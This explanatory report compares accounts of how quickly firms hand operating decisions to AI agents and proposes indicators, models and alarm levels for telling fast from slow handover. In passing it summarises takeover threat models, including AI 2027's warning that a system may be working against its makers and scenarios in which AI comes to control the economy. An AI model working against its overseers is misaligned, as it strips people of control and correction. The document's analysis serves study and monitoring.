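# Indicators that distinguish fast from slow handover of firm operations to AI

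## Three accounts of how firms come to be run by AI

Handover is the transfer of a firm's operating work and decisions from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Operating decisions are the ones a firm makes every day to stay in business, such as which claims an insurer pays, what premium it quotes, or which supplier gets an order. Writers who expect AI to take over most of this work disagree about how long the change will take. Published scenarios range from a few months to several decades. They also disagree about why it would happen, with some pointing to pressure from rivals, others to AI reaching a certain level of ability, and others to the decisions of managers, who could have decided differently.

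### One insurer, from tool to department

*Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* (Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues, 2025), an article from the consultancy BCG, describes a hypothetical insurance company that launches with no employees, charges half the usual premium and settles claims in minutes. An existing insurer would reach that point gradually. BCG sells advice on this subject, so its enthusiasm calls for some caution, but insurance is a convenient example.

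At first, a firm's staff use AI as a tool. A claims adjuster pastes a file into a chatbot, asks for a summary, questions its reading of an exclusion clause and rewrites the letter it drafts. The augmentation share is the share of AI sessions in which the user and the AI work on a task together like this. The automation share is the share in which the user hands over a task with little further input, as when the adjuster types "write the refusal letter" and sends the result unedited. In both kinds of session, the adjuster still decides whether the customer gets paid.

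Then the insurer brings in AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. The insurer's agent opens the claim, checks the policy, asks the customer for a missing photograph and queues a payment, which an adjuster clicks to approve. That click is a sign-off, meaning a person's approval of an AI action or decision before it takes effect. Effective review is sign-off that would catch a bad action. An adjuster who approves four hundred payments a day without opening the files is signing off out of habit, and the decision has in practice passed to the agent. Microsoft uses the term "frontier firm" for a company in which agents do the core work while people oversee them. According to Lukic and colleagues, Microsoft expected in April 2025 that every organisation would start becoming one within five years.

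Finally, the AI runs whole functions. The insurer drops the approval step for small claims, then for nearly all of them, and the remaining staff set limits, hear appeals and audit samples. The AI may then take over pricing or purchasing. Lukic and colleagues describe the most extreme version, in which every department has specialised agents, a lead agent assigns their tasks, and the chief executive is an AI. They wrote in October 2025 that no true AI-only firm existed, and that they did not know whether one would take five years or 15. They expect the first ones in software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, where little of the work is physical. They expect even these firms to need human founders to set the mission and sign documents, because no jurisdiction recognises an AI as a legal person. AI could therefore make all of a firm's operating decisions while people remain on the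 payroll.

As a working definition, a handover is fast if most operating decisions in leading firms pass to AI within about three years, and slow if this takes ten years or more. These cut-offs are conventions, and some published scenarios fall between them. The terms refer only to how long the handover takes, so one that began in 2040 and finished in 2042 would be fast even though it happened late.

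### Pressure from rivals

On the competitive account, firms hand their operations to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do. Critch (2021) illustrates this with a story about a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Technology companies start selling management software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff, and companies that hold back begin to fall behind. The mostly automated companies trade with each other faster than anyone else can, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their human workers.

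Critch then retells the story with the engineers' jobs going first and the managers' later, and it ends in the same place. The argument rests on both versions ending the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, if one person in a group walking to a restaurant gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Similarly, if the insurer's head of claims refuses to drop the approval step, that mostly affects which insurer drops it first.

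Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the same case as an argument about incentives. As AI gets better at investment, supply chains and the allocation of resources, they expect companies that keep strict human oversight to end up at a significant disadvantage, possibly to the point of being uncompetitive. Three other incentives push the same way:

- AI systems can be copied for the price of computing power, while a skilled person takes years to train.
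- Employers of people face payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, with few equivalents for AI.
- Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the takeover likelier.

The last of these, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, could take effect early. An insurer that stops training junior adjusters because it expects to use agents will have few senior adjusters who can review an agent's work some years later.

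The competitive account doesn't require a sudden leap in what AI can do, but it does require AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies this assumption, describing them as combining uninterrupted technical progress with a gradual loss of human power. The competitive account also assumes that a firm can beat its competitors by removing its reviewers, which neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues measure.

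### A level of ability

On the capability-threshold account, firms hand over a whole function once AI is reliable enough to run it, and hand over little before then. Suppose the insurer's agent gets one payment in twenty wrong. Someone then has to check all twenty, so the agent saves little and the pilot continues for years. Once the agent's error rate drops below the adjusters' own, the checking is no longer worth paying for, and the insurer hands the department over to AI within months.

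The best-known scenario of this type is a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, through four milestones:

| Milestone | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|
| AI does the work of the best human coder, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| AI does the same for all the thinking work in AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 |
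| AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

Staff roles at the company change as the AIs become more capable. In January each researcher manages a team of AIs. By March coding is fully automated, but the engineers stay because the AI is still weak at judging which research is worth doing. By June most of the staff cannot usefully contribute, although removing all of them would still slow research by half. In September the staff oversee the AIs roughly as a board of directors oversees a company.

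The story fits the threshold account only in part. AI already speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research by 50% in early 2026, well before the first milestone. Rivalry also matters. The company releases a cheap version of its system in July 2027 in response to competitors' releases. When researchers warn in the autumn that the newest system may be working against its makers, the main argument for continuing is that a Chinese competitor is two months behind. What happens next depends on a decision by a joint committee of company and government officials, and the story has two endings.

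They also did not mean the dates as a firm prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described a trade-off between detail and probability, and said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began. By publication, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, and a revision in July 2025 moved the median for the superhuman coder a year and a half later. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from competent research engineer to better than all humans at everything, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slowest of those speeds it would take about five years, which is not fast by the working definition.

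### Decisions that could have gone otherwise

On the deliberate-choice account, how far and how fast firms hand over operations depends on decisions by managers, owners or product makers who could have decided otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) come closest to this account in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI has its impact when better methods are turned into applications and spread through the economy, and that each stage has its own speed limit. They expect this to take decades, and they explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own course.

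Kapoor and Narayanan's companion essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), says technologies spread slowly because someone has to build useful products, train the workforce, reorganise the firm and settle the laws and norms. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. (Most definitions of AGI, artificial general intelligence, involve outperforming people at a wide range of tasks.) The essay also distinguishes capability, the capacity to solve a specified task correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. The insurer's agent may be accurate, but it has the power to pay claims without a click only if somebody at the insurer chooses to grant it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect strong business incentives against deploying AI without adequate oversight, and want regulation to reinforce those incentives where necessary.

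A slow handover is not in itself evidence that anyone chose the pace. An insurer whose records sit in four incompatible databases will be slow whatever its managers want. A slow handover can also still lead to a large change. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan's comments as implying a continuous path over the next few decades to something very much like AGI, though its author worries about having misread the view.

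This account and the competitive one disagree most sharply about how oversight affects firms. Kulveit and colleagues think that strict oversight makes a company less competitive, while Kapoor and Narayanan think that businesses have reason to avoid inadequate oversight. An insurer with an unsupervised AI claims agent might undercut all its competitors, or the agent might pay out on a wave of fraudulent claims and bring in the regulator. The answer probably depends on how much a mistake costs in each industry, so the competitive account could hold for an advertising agency while this one holds for an insurer.

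### Speed against cause

In the published works, competition does not always lead to a fast handover, nor choice to a slow one. Critch's essay includes a version called the "flash economy", which starts when a company releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use it to build organisations that run themselves. By day 60 there are dozens, and by day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company. The flash economy has the same driving force as the production web but develops many times faster.

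| Main cause | Fast (about three years or less) | In between | Slow (ten years or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from rivals | Critch: flash economy | Critch: production web, "within a few years" | Kulveit and colleagues: gradual, no dates given |
| A level of ability | Kokotajlo and colleagues: main story | Kokotajlo and colleagues: if five times slower | Separate thresholds in each sector, a possibility in Kapoor and Narayanan |
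| Deliberate choice | – | – | Narayanan and Kapoor: decades |

Some of these placements are approximate. Critch lists the production web under "slow take-offs", but in writing on AI risk "slow" often means years rather than months, and a story in which workers disappear within a few years might well count as fast here. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that any single threshold brings sudden effects. But they say that products able to automate most tasks may arrive at vastly different times in different sectors, and a long series of small thresholds would add up to a slow handover. The empty cells are also possible. For example, an owner could order that agents run the insurer by next year even if no rival is forcing the change.

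These causes can also combine. If AI claims agents became as accurate as human adjusters one March, the first insurer to switch could cut premiums in April, and the rest might follow by Christmas. That handover would begin when the agents became able to do the work and spread because of competition. The production web also combines the two causes, since it opens with researchers publishing a new algorithm.

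### What slow and fast stories have to assume

Writers on AI risk have worked out at least seven scenarios, including Critch's two, in which AI systems end up controlling the economy or all of society. The scenarios cover much more than firms, but comparing them shows what one must believe to expect a fast or a slow handover.

In the fastest account, a single system becomes so capable so quickly that nobody can respond. The few important decisions, to build the system and perhaps to release it, come early. Competition may explain why somebody was building it, but hardly matters afterwards. The flash economy account is nearly as fast, but it also requires the breakthrough to leak or be shared, because otherwise one company would keep it to itself.

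Slow scenarios do not assume a sudden leap, so they need an explanation for why many firms and governments keep deploying AI for years despite having time to notice what is happening. The usual explanation is strong incentives combined with a weak response. The more visible the trouble is, the stronger the incentives must be. In one scenario, people delegate more and more to AI without any obvious disaster, and fairly ordinary commercial pressure is enough. In the production web scenario, the loss of control is plain to see while it happens, so the pressure has to be very strong.

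The scenarios also differ over how far piecemeal fixes can keep AI systems behaving as people want. This makes no difference in the fast scenarios, because there is no time for fixes, but it matters a great deal in the slow ones. The worst case is that fixes work for a while, because each repair restores confidence and managers hand over more decisions, so much depends on the systems by the time the repairs stop working. If fixes never worked, early accidents would probably discourage people from handing over decisions, and if they always worked, there would be no problem.

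The competitive and deliberate-choice accounts can also be tested by checking whether a scenario is robust, meaning that its outcome stays the same when any one decision is changed, or fragile because it needs a dozen separate decisions to go a certain way. Critch would say that even if the insurer's board had voted to keep its reviewers, most of the industry's claims would still have passed to AI by the same year. Someone who thinks managers' choices set the pace would say that the outcome would have changed if enough boards had voted that way.

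### Why it matters to know early

The three accounts call for different remedies. If competitive pressure drives the handover, one insurer's restraint is mostly wasted, and the useful measures are those that bind the whole industry. Critch notes that it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group to change course than to persuade one member. If the handover depends on AI reaching a threshold of ability, years of modest adoption offer little reassurance, and preparation has to come before AI reaches that threshold. If managers are free to choose, it is worth persuading them one at a time, and they can act on Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to test cautiously before automating key processes.

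Waiting until it is obvious which account is right is risky, because skills that a firm has stopped teaching are slow to rebuild, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the wider loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible. Yet the accounts may look much alike at the start. In Asterisk's joint article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), three of the scenario's authors expect continuous progress that accelerates rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year. Both sides therefore predict steady progress before the acceleration. The first group also expects the acceleration fairly soon. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, puts the start of a loop in which AI improves itself 2 to 10 years away.

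The data are also delayed by publication lag, the time from the end of the period measured to the release of the figure. A one-year lag is a third of a three-year handover, but at most a tenth of a slow one. A series break is a change in question, sample or method that makes earlier and later figures incomparable, as when a survey asks insurers about "AI" in one round and "AI agents" in the next. If a survey runs every two years and has one such break in the middle of a three-year handover, it will not produce two comparable figures before the handover ends.

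## Write down what each account predicts before reading the data

The three accounts are hard to test against each other because they all predict that firms will use more AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scored the large American companies in that stock index and found that adoption had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. It rose very fast in the technology sector and slowly, though with some acceleration, elsewhere. All three accounts can explain this pattern. If thresholds set the pace, software companies went first because AI learned to write code before it could do much else. If competition does, technology companies moved quickly because they can lose their customers within a year. If managers do, technology companies moved quickly because the people who run them like technology.

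The shape of an adoption curve is limited evidence for any one account, because economists have more than one explanation for the same shape. Use of a new technology usually follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. Geroski surveys the two main explanations in *Models of Technology Diffusion*. In the "epidemic" model, firms adopt as they learn about the technology. In the "probit" model, firms differ from one another, so adoption becomes worthwhile for them at different times. Young (2007), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, argues that each mechanism produces a distinct pattern of acceleration in adoption, but warns that analyzing these patterns is "certainly no substitute for having good micro-level data", meaning data on individual adopters.

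Besides the level of AI use, the predictions should cover the shape of the curve, which firms move first, what happens after a failure, and whether firms ever go back. They should be written down before anyone looks at the data, because someone who has already seen it can make any of the accounts fit.

### If ability sets the pace

A simple version of the threshold account is in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a mathematical model of how a firm divides work between people and AI. The firm gives a task to AI when

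$$C' + \lambda R' < C + \lambda R$$

Here $C$ and $R$ are the cost and risk of having a person do the task, $C'$ and $R'$ are the cost and risk of having the AI do it, and $\lambda$ measures how averse the firm is to risk.

Suppose an insurer's adjusters cost $8 a claim and carry a risk of 1, an AI costs $1 a claim and carries a risk of 5, and $\lambda$ is 2. Cost plus $\lambda$ times risk is 10 for the adjusters and 11 for the AI, so the insurer keeps its adjusters. A new model then lowers the AI's risk to 4 and its total to 9, and the insurer switches the whole department to AI. The previous improvement, which lowered the risk from 6 to 5, had not led the insurer to replace any adjusters.

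The paper therefore predicts long periods of almost no adoption followed by rapid spread. Jumps in adoption should cluster around gains in capability, cuts in price, or approval by a regulator. The prediction about approval is useful because a jump after an approval would come without any new model. Firms should not hand operations back to people unless a term in the inequality changes, for example because the AI turns out to be riskier than they thought or the rules tighten.

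Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar result in a different way. They treat work as a sequence of steps. AI can do several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and a person checks only the output of the last one. Adding a step to a chain requires no extra checking, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain comes out right. If errors at each step are independent, a three-step chain succeeds 51% of the time when each step works 80% of the time, 86% when each works 95% of the time, and 97% at 99%. At some point in that range it becomes cheaper to hand over all three steps than to keep a person in the middle, and the firm reorganises at once. Improvements that fall short of that point may have little effect.

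Demirer and colleagues also matched a US database of occupational tasks to records of what people use Anthropic's AI for, and found that the steps AI performs are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. This supports the idea of chains, but it is only weak evidence about timing, because they compared workflows with each other and didn't follow them through a model release.

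If every firm and every task has its own threshold, many small jumps on different dates add up to a smooth curve, as in Geroski's probit model. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* also predicts that large firms will cross their thresholds first, since they can spread the fixed costs of AI over more uses. The threshold account therefore makes a sharp prediction only about similar firms doing the same task with access to the same model. Those firms should jump at about the same time, soon after a model release.

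### If rivals set the pace

Competition can push firms to automate even when doing so doesn't raise their combined profit. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how in a model of a sector with $N$ identical firms. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, $s$. The worker then spends less on the sector's products, and all $N$ firms share the resulting loss, $\ell$, equally. Each firm therefore automates a share $(s - \ell/N)/k$ of its tasks, where $k$ measures how fast AI gets harder to integrate. If the firms could agree on a common share, they would choose only $(s - \ell)/k$.

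In the authors' illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and workers spend half their income on the sector. That makes $s$ 70% of the wage and $\ell$ 35%. If we also assume that $k$ equals the wage, to get definite figures, firms acting together would automate 35% of tasks. Two firms acting separately would each automate 52.5%, and firms in a very crowded market about 70%. At 35%, each firm's profit rises by about 6% of its original wage bill. At 70%, firms have laid off most of their staff but earn the same profit as if none had automated.

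A handover without a rise in profits is thus one sign of competition, but not a very reliable one, because productivity can also dip temporarily after a firm adopts a new technology for reasons other than competition.

In the same model, automating is the best move whatever rivals do, so all firms automate at once and none visibly follows another. In Critch's production web, firms that hold back first fall behind and then give in, so only this version supports the most natural prediction, that firms follow their rivals. In both versions the pressure comes from rivals, so an insurer with twenty competitors should hand over more of its operations than one with a local monopoly.

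Firms may also follow each other for more innocent reasons. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, divide theories of imitation into those in which firms copy others that they think know something and those in which firms copy rivals so as not to fall behind. In practice the two are easy to confuse. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulates firms that adopt a technology once enough of the neighbours outperforming them have adopted it. Such a firm is both learning from its neighbours and losing to them. One way to tell the two motives apart is to look at whom a firm copies. A motor insurer in Ohio that copies one in Norway is probably learning, since they don't share any customers.

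The record of earlier technologies suggests that rivalry will be hard to detect. Karshenas and Stoneman (1993), in *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects*, studied how computer-controlled machine tools spread through British engineering firms. Differences between firms and learning from earlier adopters explained a lot of the spread. They found little evidence that the gain from adopting shrinks as more firms adopt, or that early adopters get better returns, which are the two effects that involve rivals. *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects of Technology Adoption* (2009), a study of banks' overdraft programmes, said that evidence for these effects had since remained elusive, but reported some. British engineering firms presumably did compete, so failing to find rivalry in the adoption data is only weak evidence that it was absent.

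Competition can also make firms less alike. In *Competition or Imitation?*, Barnett, Xiao and Zhou contrast this ecological theory with the theory that firms imitate each other until they look alike. An insurer that can't match its rivals' AI might survive by advertising that a person will answer the phone. Or it might go bankrupt and drop out of the data, making it look as if all firms had chosen the same approach. Any test of the competitive account therefore has to count the firms that disappeared.

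### If managers set the pace

A more cautious competitor of the invented insurer might have the same adjusters and the same AI, but a $\lambda$ of 3. After the new model comes out, the competitor's adjusters come to 11 and its AI to 13, so it keeps the adjusters. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* makes the general point that two firms with identical AI models may decide differently if they differ in their sensitivity to risk.

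Whether this counts as choice depends on where $\lambda$ comes from. If a regulator or a cautious reinsurer effectively sets it, the managers aren't deciding much. If it reflects the chief executive's temperament, it should change when the chief executive is replaced. The deliberate-choice account therefore predicts that firms of the same size, in the same market and with the same tools, will differ widely, and that these differences will track particular people and policies.

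Firms also decide what to do with the time AI saves. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a critical decision at each firm between moving workers to more valuable tasks and shedding them. Two insurers could automate the same claims work, and one might halve its staff while the other answers complaints faster.

Reversals are the most distinctive prediction and the easiest to misread. Tawil notes that many pilots of AI ordering at drive-through restaurants have failed. If the threshold account is right, those systems weren't good enough, and every chain that tried them should have dropped them at about the same time. If one chain drops a system while a nearby chain keeps the same one and does fine, dropping it looks more like a choice. A count of reversals would not distinguish these two cases.

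### The predictions side by side

| | Capability threshold | Competition | Deliberate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | Flat, then a jump after a model release, a price cut or a regulator's approval | Slow start, then faster as more rivals adopt; separate waves in separate markets | Irregular steps at single firms, on dates their managers pick |
| Who moves first | All similar firms with access, at about the same time; large firms somewhat earlier | Challengers and firms in crowded markets, then the firms losing customers to them | Firms with keen managers or owners; size and industry predict little |
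| After a failure | Every user of that system pauses until a better version arrives | The firm that failed pauses briefly; its rivals carry on | Similar firms react differently; some stay out after the fault is fixed |
| Reversals | Rare, and shared by all users when costs, risks or rules change | Rare, and costly in lost customers unless rivals reverse too | Fairly common, often after a change of management, and not ruinous |
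| Hardest to explain | Years of difference between similar firms with the same AI | Firms that hold back for years and lose nothing | Nearly every firm moving in the same quarter |

These are only tendencies, and one cause can give way to another over time. Tawil makes a similar point about the debate over AI and jobs, where slow adoption might prove the patient camp right until a research breakthrough removes the bottleneck. It is easier to ask which cause explains most of the change in one industry over one period, such as motor claims in 2027, than to ask which account is true.

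The table covers causes, so speed needs a separate prediction. Suppose the share of operating decisions that AI makes follows a logistic curve and starts at 1%. If the share takes three years to climb from 10% to 90%, it will be about 4% after one year and 16% after two. If the climb takes ten years, the share will be about 1.5% after one year and 2.4% after two. Two years of good data would easily distinguish these cases. But the calculation assumes a smooth curve, and on the threshold account the curve isn't smooth. A share that stays at 1% for two years fits a slow handover and a fast one that hasn't started yet about equally well.

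### How far one observation should move an opinion

A missing jump does not refute the threshold account, since the new model may have fallen short of the threshold. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one account than under another. If a rise in AI use has a probability of 0.95 under all three accounts, every ratio is 1, and the rise should not change anyone's opinion of the accounts.

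Bayes' rule says how to use the ratio. In its odds form, it is

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a major new model comes out and, over the next six months, insurers with access to it don't increase the share of claims they pay without approval. The probability of this result is 0.2 if thresholds drive the handover, and 0.5 if either competition or choice does. Before the release, each account had a probability of one third.

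The odds of the threshold account against the other two together start at 1 to 2, or 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.5, which is 0.4. Multiplying gives odds of 0.2, or 1 to 5, and that is a probability of one sixth, about 17%. The other two rise to about 42% each. They have gained nothing on one another, because the observation was equally probable under both. (If it hadn't been, one would multiply each account's prior probability by the probability of the observation under it, and then divide each result by the total.)

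If the insurers had handed over more claims after the release, the probabilities would have been 0.8 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.6, and the probability of the threshold account would have risen to about 44%. Someone who lowers an account's probability when no jump appears must raise it when one does. The two changes need not be the same size, and here the missing jump is the stronger evidence.

The weakest number is the 0.2, which is a judgement. A defender of the threshold account might say 0.4, on the grounds that most model releases won't cross any threshold in insurance. The ratio would then be 0.8, and the account's probability would fall only to 29%. This is still a real disagreement, but it is much smaller and clearer than the one between thresholds and competition, and the two sides can discuss it before the model comes out.

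### Indicators that share a cause

Suppose that three sources are flat in those six months: the usage logs, a survey of insurers, and advertisements for claims adjusters. The ratio of 0.4 can be applied once for each source only if the sources are independent under each account. Doing so would give a combined ratio of 0.064 and leave the threshold account with a probability of 3%.

But perhaps all three are flat because the AI supplier limited access to the new model while it fixed a security problem. In that case, the second and third sources add little evidence to the first. The correct ratio for the survey compares how probable a flat survey is under each account, given that the logs are flat. If that probability is 0.95 under every account, the ratio is 1, and the threshold account stays at 17%.

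In practice nobody can estimate all these conditional probabilities. A rough substitute is to group two indicators whenever there is an obvious event that could move both. A price cut by one AI supplier would raise usage, survey answers and spending figures together, so those three belong in one group and should count as roughly one indicator. A record of whether insurers reopened closed departments would probably belong in another group.

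### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The best-known attempt at such a list comes from the economist William Nordhaus and concerns a larger question, whether computing and AI were about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version published in a journal in 2021) set the threshold at growth of 20% a year.

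In the underlying model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital as capital gets cheaper. If it is above one, "information capital" such as computers and software accounts for a growing share of production. Information capital also produces more information capital, so growth is self-reinforcing. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10% a year, growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years.

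Nordhaus then applied six tests to American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) revives the exercise with monthly updates and keeps three of the six tests.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | In the Stanford tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Ambiguous; close to one | Dropped: timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
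| Productivity growth is rising | Negative; about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Kept |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but not at 80% until around 2100 | Kept |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: direction unclear |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Kept |
| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now: no regular estimates |

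Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The two positive results were weak, and simple extrapolation put the event a century or more away.

That extrapolation deserves some suspicion because it assumes capital's share will keep rising in a straight line, by about half a percentage point a year, while the theory being tested predicts a sharp upward curve. Nordhaus calls it a primitive exercise. A commenter under *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, objected that it relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change.

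Two problems with the list also apply to the handover of firms. Nordhaus calls rising productivity growth the most important implication of the model, but adds that it doesn't provide "a strong differential diagnosis", since productivity can rise for other reasons. Its likelihood ratio is therefore too close to 1. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives the example of firms that cut surplus hours after a downturn, which raises output per hour without any new technology.

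The two accounts also disagree about the capital-output ratio. Nordhaus expected it to rise as a singularity approached. The Stanford team thinks some kinds of capital may accumulate early on, but that each unit would eventually produce more and more, so the ratio would fall. If nobody had written down a direction, people could have taken either a rise or a fall as confirmation.

The tests also overlap. Nordhaus explains in a footnote that the third and fourth are arithmetically related, because both use the value of capital and the value of output. Given this overlap and one ambiguous result, the six tests provide less evidence than six independent tests with clear results would.

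### Alarm levels

An alarm level is the value at which an indicator should make somebody change their mind or act. It should be fixed in advance, for much the same reason as the predictions. With a dozen indicators, one is nearly always close to a record, and a person who picks the level afterwards can find an alarm or avoid one as they please.

The Stanford tracker applies the same rule to each of its twelve indicators. The team fits a trend to the data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997, and simulates many ways the series could have continued if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It then compares the latest one-year average with the simulations. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, one at or above the 80th as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence.

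On 1 July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab classed two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. It saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. An earlier version of the page had classed real interest rates as neutral, but by July they were classed as mild evidence. The written comment beside them hadn't changed, so the new rating came from the classification rule rather than a change of opinion.

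Six of the twelve indicators are raised, compared with the 2.4 one would expect to reach the 80th percentile by chance if nothing had changed and the simulations were accurate. But three of the six measure the share of software or information equipment in some part of the capital stock, so they aren't independent. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' assets, are continuing a rise that began before modern AI. They score highly because the rule compares them with a trend that went flat in 2010. The team did this deliberately, to count persistent trends as evidence. An indicator can therefore count as "strong evidence" just by continuing an earlier rise, which does little to show whether AI is sustaining it.

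### The Carnegie indicators

Tawil's list is closer to the question of firms. The paper sorts opinion on AI and jobs into three camps: the alarmed, who expect AI to replace much office work within about a decade; the patient, who expect decades of gradual change; and the excited, who expect AI to create more work than it removes. To follow the argument between them, Tawil recommends monitoring three groups of data:

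- how capable and reliable AI is, from tests on real work tasks, tests of long-range planning, and experiments on productivity
- how much the first movers are adopting it, from business spending and usage data, with junior hiring and financial markets as noisier signs
- whether AI is supporting workers or replacing them, from wages, output, time use and job advertisements

Capability data bear most directly on the threshold account, because looking for a jump requires knowing when ability improved. The paper's figures also show how much depends on naming the test beforehand. On 220 professional tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. That same month, the best AI system matched the human standard on about 4% of a set of freelance projects that would take a person several days. A proponent of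 the threshold account could later cite the first result to say that AI crossed the threshold in March, or the second to say that it was nowhere near.

Data on first movers can help separate competition from choice, but only if they identify individual firms. Total spending on AI shows only that spending is rising. The third group of indicators shows how far work has passed from people to AI, but is little help in explaining why. This matters less for Tawil's purposes, because his three camps disagree about speed and jobs more than about causes. Finding the cause also requires the comparisons in the table of predictions: between similar firms, between crowded and quiet markets, and before and after a release.

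Tawil also asks researchers to identify thresholds that would trigger stronger action by governments, but doesn't propose any figures. For the handover of firms, an alarm might require the regulator to start auditing a sample of claims paid without a person's approval if the ten largest motor insurers pay more than 30% of claims this way for two quarters running (the numbers are again invented). This alarm specifies a measure, a level and a response. It should also specify what happens if an insurer changes how it defines an approval during that period.

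The probability at which to act depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If missing a fast handover would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth acting once the probability of a fast handover passes 10%, even though it is still unlikely. An unnecessary audit would do little harm, so a low probability is enough to justify one. A ban on unapproved payments would need a higher probability because it would do much more harm if the alarm were false.

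## Read automation and augmentation shares in AI usage logs

When people use an AI model over the internet, their requests pass through the computers of the company that hosts it, so that company can observe people delegating work without having to ask them about it. One public series based on such logs is the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, and since February 2025 it has published figures on how people divide work between themselves and the model. The figures cover several products, and an insurer might use any of them:

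- Claude.ai is the chat website and app, where an adjuster might ask about an exclusion clause.
- The API (application programming interface) lets a firm's own software send requests to Claude, so a claims system could forward each new claim without anyone typing.
- Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software.
- Cowork, launched in January 2026, is a similar agent for people who aren't programmers.

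### From a conversation to a percentage

For its first report, Anthropic sampled about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept only those about work, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). *Economic primitives*, Anthropic's January 2026 report, uses a sample of a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from November 2025. The Claude.ai sample covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, which are mostly consumer accounts.

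Claude then matches each transcript to a task in a US database of occupational tasks, which lets researchers separate coding from office work. It also assigns each conversation to one of five patterns. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's researchers see only totals for groups of conversations, so they rely on Claude to sort the conversations correctly.

| Pattern | What the user does | Example at an insurer | Counts as |
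|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | "Write the refusal letter" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and comments on the result | "Write the refusal letter", then "make it less formal" | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Redrafts the letter with Claude, paragraph by paragraph | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | "What does this exclusion clause cover?" | Augmentation |
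| Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | "Did I miss anything in this letter?" | Augmentation |

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart. A conversation in which an adjuster sends two corrections could count as either, and which label it gets changes the automation share.

Some conversations fit none of the patterns, so the automation share depends on whether the denominator includes them. For example, the February 2026 sample for the United Arab Emirates contained 4,704 Claude.ai conversations. A copy of the data released with Handa, Tamkin and colleagues' *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) and its successors lists 1,533 of them as directive and 438 as feedback loops, so 1,971 were automated, or 41.9% of the total. Excluding the 145 that fitted no pattern raises the share to 43.2%.

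Anthropic's first report put automation at 43% and augmentation at 57%, according to a summary of Handa and colleagues' paper. Its later reports give 41% and 56% for the same period. The figures probably differ because the first report left unclassifiable conversations out of the total. The documentation for the September 2025 data, reproduced on the data-sharing site Baselight, defines the automation percentage as a share of classifiable conversations only. Comparing the 43% with a later figure for all conversations would understate any rise in automation by two points.

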